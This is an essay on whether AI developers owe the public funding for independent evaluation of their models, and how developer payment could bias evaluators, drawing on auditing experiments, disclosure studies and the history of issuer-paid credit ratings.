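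For the largest developers, the cost is small. Anthropic expects to spend $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, or $200 million a year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which comes to $68 billion a year at that rate. The $200 million is about 0.3% of that revenue, and also about 0.3% of the $70 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months.

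But revenue isn't profit. AP reports that Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, although $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. The operating result is a better guide to what Anthropic can afford. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss, losing $567 million in the quarter. Spending another $50 million a quarter on scrutiny would have made that loss about 9% bigger. That is noticeable but not crippling, and a company that loses money still has to pay for safety, just as an unprofitable airline still has to service its planes.

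A developer with $1 billion in revenue would be in a different position, since $200 million would be a fifth of it, but nobody is asking for that much. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a person-year. In 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Its two authors compared that amount to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

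The first premise is the weak one. Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) raises two difficulties for the idea that those who can pay should. If it doesn't matter who caused a problem, it is hard to explain why anyone in particular owes the money. The principle can also penalize people who became able to pay by doing something valuable. Both apply here. Walmart could easily afford $200 million a year, but it would be odd to say that it owes the public an evaluation of Claude. And a charge based only on revenue would take more from a careful developer with a popular product than from a reckless one with few customers. So the ability to pay can't establish the duty by itself. It mainly helps answer a developer that admits it creates risks but says it can't afford to have anyone check them.

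A developer could answer that it worries more about its rivals than about the money. If it alone pays for evaluation, the fee is the smallest of its disadvantages. Its engineers spend weeks answering questions, a release may be delayed, and the evaluators may publish flaws that the rivals' models share but that nobody has looked for. Customers and investors may then move to companies that seem to have fewer flaws only because no one has examined them. In the worst case, the most careful developer falls behind, the least careful one leads the field, and the public is less safe than if nobody had paid.

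This objection to paying is weaker than it looks. A difference of 0.3% of revenue is unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Delays and bad publicity matter more, but they come from the scrutiny and would occur even if a foundation paid for it. A developer that finds them unbearable is objecting to being examined at all. A company must also control its own risks whatever its rivals do, just as a trucking firm must maintain its brakes even if its competitors don't. The objection does give developers a good reason to want a levy, because none of them would be at a disadvantage if they all had to pay.

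### Bearing the cost without gaining control

If the arguments above are right, a developer that funds scrutiny is closer to someone settling a debt than to a customer. In that case, it shouldn't have a customer's power over the work or decide how the money is spent, just as a company that pays a court fee can't choose the judge.

None of the arguments for paying gives developers a right to control the work. If a company's own word about a risk isn't good enough, the company shouldn't choose who checks that risk, since it could pick someone likely to agree. For the same reason, it shouldn't set the questions. The power to stop paying is also a form of control, though it's easier to overlook. Even if a public body chose the evaluator and the evaluator chose the questions, a developer that could cancel next year's money could punish a report it disliked.

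Kalkar and colleagues build their proposal on this distinction. Companies would pay but could not choose their evaluator or influence the result. They could challenge an evaluator only if it had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications. That is reasonable, because a developer has a legitimate interest in keeping a competitor's business partner out of its records. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would bias them against the developer.

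Many people who work on evaluation want something similar. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that Bak-Coleman criticized, has more than a hundred signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It does not object to developers' money as such, but asks that no payment depend on the findings, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and that they can be confident of staying funded after reaching unflattering conclusions. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it is Anthropic's business partner.

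Some critics think that removing the payer's control would not be enough, because scrutiny is only worth having if people can believe it, and money from the examined party makes it less believable. A football club can't buy a fair referee, however generous and sincere it is, because nobody will trust the decisions of a referee it has paid. Likewise, the more a developer paid, the less assurance the public might get. Bak-Coleman, who invites comparison with the tobacco and drug industries, argues that an evaluator's independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would think it free from undue influence, not on what the evaluator declares. He takes this test from METR, whose conflict-of-interest policy has staff consider whether a reasonable person who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. By that standard, a payment could compromise an evaluator's independence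 by reducing trust in its assessment, even if the findings stayed the same.

But METR's test is about a person who knows the full details, and those can vary a lot. If people know only that Anthropic paid for a report on Anthropic, most of them should trust it less. They would have much less reason to worry if they knew that Anthropic was legally obliged to pay, that somebody else had picked the evaluator, and that the money would arrive whatever the report concluded. Football clubs pay for referees through their leagues, and few fans object to that arrangement. A little of the damage would remain, because an evaluator funded by a charge on the AI industry has some interest in the industry's survival, but that is a much weaker influence than the need to please a particular company.

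So the objection counts against most direct payments, but developers still have a duty to pay in a way that doesn't compromise the result. This is hard now because the pooled or government funding that Anthropic says it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Developers should help create it. In the meantime, where donors can cover the work, as METR's currently seem able to, direct payment would add little and sacrifice some credibility. Where nobody else will pay, an evaluation funded by the developer is usually better than none, as long as readers can see who paid and on what terms.

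### Whom developers owe

Developers owe the people they put at risk a duty to fund evaluation. Those people include some who have never used a chatbot and some in countries with no AI companies. Evaluators do the work, but METR has no more claim on Anthropic's money than a particular garage has on the money of a driver whose brakes need checking.

Developers owe this money to the public, so they still owe it if an evaluator turns it down. METR protects its reputation by refusing developers' cash, but Anthropic and OpenAI still owe the public the cost of scrutiny and have to cover it some other way. Nor can a developer settle the debt by giving generously to an evaluator it likes, unless the public gets trustworthy findings as a result. A legislature may decide where the money goes, since it acts for the public.

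Paying a levy could therefore satisfy the duty, and probably better than a donation could, but the levy would have to raise enough for the work. A developer that lobbied the rate down to a token amount and then paid it would have obeyed the law but would still owe most of the debt. Scrutiny also needs more than money, so a developer that paid the levy in full but kept evaluators away from its unreleased models would not have given the public much assurance.

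It is harder to say whether developers have a duty to campaign for a levy. *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney 2016) lists six possible responses when others fail to do their part against climate change. They include settling for a less ambitious target, taking on the others' share, and changing incentives so that more people do their part in future, for example by building institutions or campaigning. Caney thinks the right response depends on what each party is in a position to do. Large developers are in a good position to campaign because legislators listen to them. A successful campaign would also achieve more than a gift, since the law would bind their rivals as well.

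But a campaign for a levy protects nobody until the law passes, and it may fail. Outsiders also can't easily tell a sincere campaign from a half-hearted one. A developer that campaigned for a levy but paid for no scrutiny would be like a factory owner who lobbies for clean rivers while dumping waste in one. Campaigning can't replace paying its own share, though it might be the right way to deal with the shares of developers that refuse to pay.

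### When two developers out of three refuse

Suppose that proper scrutiny of the industry costs 90 a year, that three developers each owe 30, and that two of them refuse to pay. What should the third do?

A developer whose rivals refuse to pay should still pay at least its own 30. The philosopher Liam Murphy has given the most sustained defense of the view that other people's failures don't increase what we owe. He applies it to duties to help, which he thinks people hold as a group. Duties not to harm bind each person separately. A developer's duty to provide assurance about risks it creates is closer to a duty not to harm, so its rivals' refusal doesn't reduce that duty. The difficult question is what to do about the missing 60.

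Philosophers often approach such questions through a case from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any one of the ten adults on the shore could rescue them all. Each adult ought to rescue one child, but nine adults leave. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* compares two views of what the last adult must do. On one view, she must save all ten children, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had blocked the others' way. On the other, she must save only one child, her fair share, because the people who left are responsible for the rest. Even Murphy, who defends a fair-share principle, thinks it may not apply to some special emergencies. Kugelberg and Stemplowska find the fair-share view hard to defend. They think unfairness is unlikely to cancel the duty to help when the sacrifice is small enough and the stakes are high enough.

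Others agree that the unfairness is real but not decisive. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, argue that countries have a reason to make up for others' failure to cut emissions. According to *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, a person who doesn't contribute wrongs both the people they fail to help and the people who have to cover for them. If funding scrutiny were like rescuing children or cutting emissions, a rich developer that could easily afford another 60 should probably pay the full 90.

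But the value of scrutiny depends partly on who pays for it, whereas saving a drowning child or preventing a ton of carbon dioxide emissions does the same good whoever does it. To see how much the source of funding could matter, suppose the evaluator also receives 30 a year from a foundation for other work.

| What happens | Money for scrutiny of the industry | Evaluator's total income | Largest share from one developer |
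|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers pay 30 | 90 | 120 | 25% |
| One developer pays 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| One developer pays 90 | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| One developer pays 30 and the government adds 60 | 90 | 120 | 25% |

If the willing developer pays 90, the evaluator can afford all the work, but it then gets three-quarters of its income from a company it examines and would lose most of its staff if that company left. Without the foundation, all its income would come from that company. If the developer pays only 30, the evaluator can do just a third of the work and still gets half its income from one developer. The government's 60 pays for the rest of the work and makes the evaluator less dependent on the developer, whose own money can't do both.

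Another difficulty, not shown in the table, is that the evaluator is supposed to examine the two companies that refused. If it criticizes them, they can dismiss the criticism because a competitor paid for it. If it praises the company that paid, people have little reason to believe it. The two companies may also deny the evaluator access, which the willing developer can't grant on their behalf. The extra 60 would then pay for little more than tests of models they have already released.

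Kugelberg and Stemplowska adapt an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B prevents the nausea. It is best to take both, but if pill B runs out, taking neither is better than taking pill A alone. Developers' money is like pill A, because it pays for the work but creates dependence. Spreading the cost over several companies is like pill B, because it keeps the evaluator from depending too much on any one of them. When the other companies drop out, tripling the remaining company's contribution could do more harm than good.

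It could still be right for the developer to pay the 90 if the testing is urgent, no one else will fund it, and the developer irrevocably gives several years' money in advance to a body that chooses the evaluators. It would then have little left to threaten anyone with, and its large share of the evaluators' income would matter less. If it won't give up that control, it should pay its 30, give the evaluators full access to its own systems, and lobby for the government to provide the other 60 or for a law making its rivals pay it. The rivals have wronged the developer as well as the public, so it could fairly ask for a levy that also charges them for the years they didn't pay.

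## How can payment influence an evaluator's findings?

An evaluator paid by a developer can mislead the public without taking a bribe or lying. It may soften a finding because it wants next year's contract. The developer may hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report, or agree on a contract that leaves out an awkward question. The evaluator's staff may also interpret unclear evidence in their client's favor while believing they are being fair. A rule that prevents one of these problems may do little to prevent the others.

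### The fear of losing a client

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and must choose between reporting it plainly and playing it down. If it cares only about money, playing it down pays when

qV > pR

Here q is the added chance that a critical report loses the client, V is the value of the client's future fees, p is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and R is what the evaluator would then lose. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the client pays $2 million a year, and the evaluator values each year's money at 0.9 of the previous year's. The future fees are then worth $1.8 million plus $1.62 million and so on, for a total of $18 million.

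| Case | Gain from leniency (qV) | Expected loss (pR) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, p = 0.05, R = $100 million | $9 million | $5 million | Leniency |
| The same, but exposure is twice as likely (p = 0.1) | $9 million | $10 million | Honesty |
| As in the first case, but the evaluator has only $20 million to lose | $9 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| As in the first case, but a third party assigns the evaluator, so q = 0 | $0 | $5 million | Honesty |

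Raising the chance of exposure to 10% only just makes leniency unprofitable, and a larger fee would make it profitable again. Assignment works better, because if a critical report can't lose the evaluator its next contract, the size of the fee no longer matters. The small evaluator is the most worrying case because it can't lose more than it has, so leniency would be profitable unless the chance of exposure were above 45%.

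V should include everything the client can take away. For Accenture, that means both the evaluation fees and its joint business with Anthropic. METR takes no fees, but it would lose valuable access if a developer cut it off in response to a harsh report.

Real evaluators also care about things other than money, and many took the job because they worry about AI. No one knows the true value of q, and the best clues come from auditing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a cheap first contract in the hope of profitable work later, and so has more to lose by annoying the client. But they admit that there is only indirect evidence that hiring and firing make audits worse.

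Large firms depend less on any single client, but Moore and colleagues found the research inconclusive on whether larger firms are more independent. They point out that a partner's career can depend on one account even when the firm's survival doesn't. Anthropic's money would be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, for example, but the person who runs Accenture's work for Anthropic may have a much larger V, relative to their own income, than Accenture does.

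### Few clients and hidden failures

Having many clients can keep an evaluator honest, because a scandal involving one could drive away the rest. Suppose an evaluator has n clients, each worth $18 million to it, and would lose them all if its leniency toward one were exposed. If q is the chance that leniency keeps a client who would otherwise leave, and p is the chance of exposure, leniency pays when q is greater than p times n. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.05, it pays for an evaluator with fewer than ten clients but not for one with more. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specializes in them will have trouble finding ten clients.

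The chance of exposure is also likely to be low. The problem that the evaluator played down must first cause visible harm, and outsiders must then show that the evaluator should have reported it. If the first has a 20% chance and the second a 25% chance, p is 5%. Bond defaults are public, and rating agencies grade enough bonds that people can compare the ratings with the outcomes. But a developer may replace a model that could help someone build a biological weapon after a year in which nobody tried to use it that way, so a lenient report on that model would look as accurate as an honest report on a safe one.

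Other evaluators can raise the chance that a biased finding is exposed by repeating tests on a model after its release, but they can't repeat a study of a developer's internal records. So the fear of exposure is weakest in embedded evaluation.

### Choosing among honest reports

Evaluator shopping can mislead people even if no evaluator is lenient. Three honest evaluators might independently score a model's safety, with scores that are right on average but contain random errors that follow a bell curve. If the developer publishes only the best score, it will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. With five evaluators, that average error rises to about 1.16 standard deviations.

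A developer that chooses which evaluation to publish can turn a fail into a pass. If a model's true safety is one standard deviation below the pass mark, a single evaluator would wrongly pass it about 16% of the time, but at least one of three would pass it about 40% of the time. If the developer had to publish all three scores, readers could average them. The average would have no bias, and its typical error would be only 58% as large as one evaluator's. Three reports can therefore inform the public better or worse than one would, depending on who decides which to publish.

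The more evaluators disagree, the more a developer can gain by shopping for a favorable evaluation. Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea in 2009 to explain why bond ratings became too generous only in the years before the financial crisis, even though sellers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. Honest agencies agree closely about a simple bond but disagree more about a complex one, which lets the seller pick the most favorable rating.

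Evaluating AI is like rating complicated bonds in that estimates can vary widely. METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress, for example, are far apart. A developer that could choose among such figures could pick a favorable one without hiring a second evaluator.

Readers can allow for a developer shopping around for favorable findings if they know how many evaluators it approached, but developers rarely publish their contracts. Developers may also shop before signing anything, by asking around and hiring the evaluator with the mildest views. The findings can then favor the developer even though the evaluator reports what it believes.

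A developer can get a similar result from a single honest evaluator by choosing what it examines. Suppose a model might be dangerous in ten areas, the developer privately knows of trouble in two, and the evaluator has time for five. An evaluator that picks five at random will miss both problems about 22% of the time, but a developer that makes the choice can ensure that both are missed. The report may be entirely true, and a careful reader will see which five areas it covers, but not why the developer chose them. A rule about fees alone would therefore achieve little. The contract must also let the evaluator add questions, or at least say publicly which ones it wanted to ask.

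### Can competition or reputation solve it?

A bigger market might help if evaluators with good reputations attracted more business and lax ones lost it. Economists have examined this possibility most closely for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model a market in which an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The seller pays only if it publishes that rating. Some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If the agency praises an investment against its own evidence and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

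A single agency in this market inflates its ratings when the fee it can earn by doing so is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. This is much like the comparison between qV and pR. Inflation is more likely when many investors are trusting, because the seller can charge them more and pay the agency more. It is also more likely when the seller is a large or repeat customer. An agency that always gives good ratings leaves the market worse off than having no agency, because trusting investors buy too much and the others learn nothing. In AI, a worthless evaluation could likewise be worse than none if a company or government relied on it to use a model more widely.

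Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two truthful agencies surprisingly produce less total benefit than one truthful agency. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance to find a good rating and hide a bad one. Competition can still help in one case, since two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. But when they extend the model so that the value of a reputation depends on future profits, a single agency always does better.

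The result shows that adding evaluators is not enough if developers can withhold the worst reports. It doesn't show that AI should have only one evaluator. The proof requires a sizeable share of trusting investors, and shopping disappears if everyone understands it. A single evaluator could also make mistakes that nobody else was in a position to notice.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that the seller pay the rating agency before seeing the rating, so that the agency is not rewarded for a good one. They also recommend that every commissioned rating become public automatically, so that the seller cannot shop for the best one. In their model, the two measures together give the best possible outcome. However, an agency that is paid whatever it writes may stop spending on careful work, so Bolton and colleagues also want a regulator to check its methods. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends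 on results resembles the first measure, but without automatic publication a developer could still shop for a favorable evaluation.

Reputation is an imperfect safeguard because an agency can profit from exploiting it. In the one-agency model of *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), the agency may rate accurately for years until investors trust it, then collect fees for inflated ratings until they lose that trust. Its incentive to tell the truth is weaker when more of its business comes from complex products. This is a concern for specialist AI evaluators, which have no simpler line of work whose income depends on their reputation. A long record of honest reports would also be weaker evidence about the next report than it seems, especially if that report is worth much more money. Mathis and colleagues conclude that agencies need a different business model, with a central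 platform between the seller and the agency.

Some economists are less pessimistic. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, show that reputation can keep ratings sound even when sellers pay for them, and they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than seller payment. But they agree that letting sellers keep ratings private distorts information. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, take a middle position, arguing that the value of a reputation changes with fees, the likelihood of defaults and the competition for analysts. Two of these factors currently look unfavorable for AI evaluation, since few failures can be traced to an evaluator and developers can outbid evaluators for staff.

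### Bias without intent

In all these models, a lenient evaluator knows it is being lenient. Moore and colleagues think most professionals with a conflict of interest don't. In what they call "moral seduction", small pressures build up until people slant their conclusions while still believing they are objective. People notice evidence for the conclusion they want and look harder for flaws in evidence against it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed experiments on negotiation in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and attributed people's self-serving views of what was fair to the same selective reading of evidence.

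The bias can also grow over time. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. This is a hypothesis, but it is easy to imagine in AI. An evaluator that accepted a weak safety argument for one model would have to admit its mistake to reject the same argument for the next.

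In the most relevant experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five difficult cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No money was at stake and nobody had to face a client. The participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", so they had good reason to be careful.

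An eight-point difference isn't enormous, but the groups differed only in a line about who had hired them. The auditors' own valuations, a second measure, differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment also tested whether auditors were more lenient when they judged the company's figures before working out their own. The order made no significant difference. That is mildly reassuring about evaluators who review a developer's own safety report, although five short cases are a weak test.

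Two further experiments looked at what causes the bias. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All of them read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it was close to the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the panel's.

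Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's success, and some could win future business from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, and even agents on a fixed fee were biased. In the other experiment, all agents received a fixed fee and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients. The bias appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and acquaintance didn't clearly increase it.

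These results suggest that it matters whom evaluators think they are working for, perhaps more than how much they earn. But they don't show that money is harmless, because each experiment had only 56 agents, split among three conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only around $10, and a few minutes of conversation is very different from four months in a developer's office. Unlike evaluators, whose job is to be neutral, the agents had to take a side. The auditors' role was closer to an evaluator's, and their bias was smaller.

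If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will reduce it less than the simple model predicts. Evaluators who believe their report is fair don't expect anyone to expose it as biased, so they have no reason to weigh p and R. Having a public body assign evaluators would help more, particularly if they came to see that body as their client. But it wouldn't make them neutral if they spent every day with the developer's staff and heard mainly the developer's side.

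Scholars disagree about how much reform this evidence justifies. In 2006 the accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before making reforms. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their case doesn't depend on proving that any particular auditor was biased. Such proof is hard to get because unconscious bias leaves no incriminating emails, and Moore and colleagues say that proving a conflict of interest caused one bad audit is almost as hard as proving that smoking caused one person's cancer.

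### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, as Transluce and METR do, so that readers can treat the findings with more caution. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the suggestion but got only a ten-second look at the jar from about three feet away, and they earned more if they guessed accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the advisers' figures.

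| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and may also feel less guilty because the estimators have been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than those who didn't know about the conflict.

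People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another study in the dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the person who suggested it was trying to push their estimate up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

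Later experiments had more favorable results for disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, objected that the estimators in the coin experiment had to rely on the advice and couldn't punish bad advisers. In their version, investors could refuse to invest, which left the adviser with no extra earnings, and some could pay to have a bad adviser penalized. Disclosure alone no longer made the advice worse, but didn't improve it enough either. Disclosure combined with penalties markedly reduced the bias and made investors' estimates more accurate. Other researchers found that disclosure helps when advisers can build reputations, or when their profession has a strong norm of putting clients first.

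Cain, who co-wrote the original study, defended its finding with Banker in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). They argued that the newer experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew the range containing the true value, so advice outside it was plainly dishonest, and Church and Kuang's penalties then worked automatically. Doctors and other professionals usually work in gray areas, where biased advice can be sincere and nobody can prove otherwise.

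AI evaluation is also mostly a gray area, so the reply is partly persuasive. But a professional evaluator is in a very different position from students guessing at coins, because it writes for experts, journalists and rival evaluators who can criticize its methods. Disclosing some free tokens seems unlikely to make METR more lenient. The more realistic danger is that a developer discloses a payment and then treats the conflict as dealt with, while readers know they should discount the report but not by how much. A business customer can respond by choosing another model, as Church and Kuang's investors could keep their money, but people who never chose to use the model have no such option, even though it might harm them.

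## What did payment by issuers do to credit ratings?

Credit rating agencies have charged bond issuers for about half a century, so economists can compare thousands of ratings with what happened afterwards. Nobody can yet do this for evaluations of AI models. The evidence suggests that agencies give somewhat higher ratings when the issuer pays. The effect was small for ordinary corporate bonds. The worst failures came in complicated mortgage securities, where the issuer could also bargain over the analysis and take the deal to another agency.

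### How issuers came to pay

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The company or government that borrows the money is called the issuer, and the bond's rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay it. S&P, one of the two largest agencies, uses a scale from AAA down to D, with smaller steps such as A+, A and A-. A rating of D means the bond is already in default. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as "investment grade" and the rest as "junk". Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss rate below 0.05%, and BBB investments below 1%, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the financial crisis.

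The first ratings appeared in 1909, and for decades investors paid for them by subscription. That works only if subscribers don't pass the ratings on. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Issuers were willing to pay because a good rating lets them borrow at a lower interest rate. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost $212,500. Frequent issuers could ask for special terms.

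The law also made ratings hard to do without. Regulators let banks hold less capital against losses if their investments had high ratings, and barred some pension funds and insurers from holding junk bonds. Issuers therefore needed ratings whether or not anyone believed them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, designated the agencies whose ratings counted for such purposes, which made it harder for newcomers to compete. By some accounts, Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued about 98% of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a Senate investigation. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that under such rules a rating could affect the market even if it gave investors no information about risk.

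### How a mortgage security got its AAA

Suppose a bank pools mortgages worth $100 million and sells two bonds backed by them. Homeowners' payments go first to the holders of an $80 million bond, and only then to the holders of a $20 million bond. The holders of the larger bond lose money only if losses on the mortgages exceed $20 million, so an agency might rate that bond AAA. If the bank persuades the agency to rate $85 million AAA, it can sell another $5 million at the low interest rate of a very safe bond, but the AAA bondholders then lose money once losses exceed $15 million. Banks and agencies therefore argued mostly about how much of a deal deserved AAA.

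Before 2008, banks also bought lower-rated slices of perhaps a hundred mortgage pools, combined them and cut the result into slices again. They called this a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the rating agencies rated much of it AAA too.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a bank obtained those grades. Agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank could test designs until one scored well. It then sent an outline to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to the analysts. The two sides went back and forth over the assumptions, often before the bank had finished choosing the assets. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The bank had a strong reason to push for the promised ratings because the sale usually couldn't go ahead without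 them.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) includes emails that show some of that pushing. In August 2004, S&P staff planned a meeting to discuss adjusting their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". In June 2005, another S&P employee warned that changing criteria to win business was putting the whole franchise at risk. In 2007, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted Moody's revised fees on the assumption that Moody's would help find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. Levin told the hearing that bankers also swapped in worse assets at the last minute and tried to have uncooperative analysts removed.

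These emails were selected, and Griffin and Tang note that the SEC found only a few embarrassing ones after going through more than two million. So they are good evidence that banks applied pressure, but not of how often it worked.

In one deal, an agency acted against its own analyst's opinion. In early 2007 the Swiss bank UBS asked for ratings on a CDO called Vertical, and its banker failed to cooperate with the analysts. An S&P analyst told colleagues that the deal would probably not perform. In April both S&P and Moody's rated its top four slices AAA anyway, and six months later both downgraded the deal.

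The rating agencies began mass downgrades in July 2007, and S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities on a single day in January 2008. By February 2010, 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) had fallen to junk, as had 91% of those issued in 2007.

Payment by issuers can't explain all of this. The agencies had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, many loan applications were fraudulent, and house prices stopped rising. An agency funded by subscriptions would have made mistakes too. But some of the other causes are hard to separate from issuer payment. Both agencies were short of analysts despite record profits. When S&P adopted a much stricter mortgage model in July 2006, it chose not to retest the securities it had already rated. Retesting them would probably have led to downgrades and angered issuers.

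### What the studies can attribute to payment

The best evidence comes from the 1970s, long before the crisis. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978, before and after S&P's switch. S&P was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's once issuers paid. The estimated average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

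The switch probably caused the rise in S&P's ratings, since a change in the economy would have moved Moody's ratings as well. S&P also became more generous only where the conflict of interest was greater, with bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined both agencies' switches and found that their ratings became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with those of agencies that investors still paid. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. Both effects could be real, since a paying client might share more information and also expect a better rating. AI evaluators face the same mix of better access and pressure to be lenient, because they depend on developers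 for most of what they learn.

Griffin and Tang studied the crisis era, using one large agency's records for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. The difference favored the issuer in 84% of deals, and the actual AAA share was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The gap was largest for the weakest fifth of deals, where the agency rated 69.4% AAA and the model implied 42.6%. In the strongest fifth, where 85.3% was rated AAA, there was almost no gap.

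The deals that analysts' adjustments helped most later suffered more severe downgrades than the others, as the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), confirms. Analysts are supposed to use judgment, but if their adjustments had reflected things the model missed, these deals should have held up as well as the rest. The working paper estimated that if the agency had kept to its model and its own default standards, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about $86 billion less in total. This is strong evidence that the ratings were too high, but weaker evidence about why, because the study didn't compare the agency with one paid by investors. General optimism about housing might also have led to generous adjustments, though it doesn't obviously explain why the worst deals got the biggest ones.

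Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition improves ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the growth was faster in some industries than in others. They used those differences to see how the older agencies responded, with 19,630 observations of company ratings from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, or about one in nine after allowing for differences between companies. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times where it was high.

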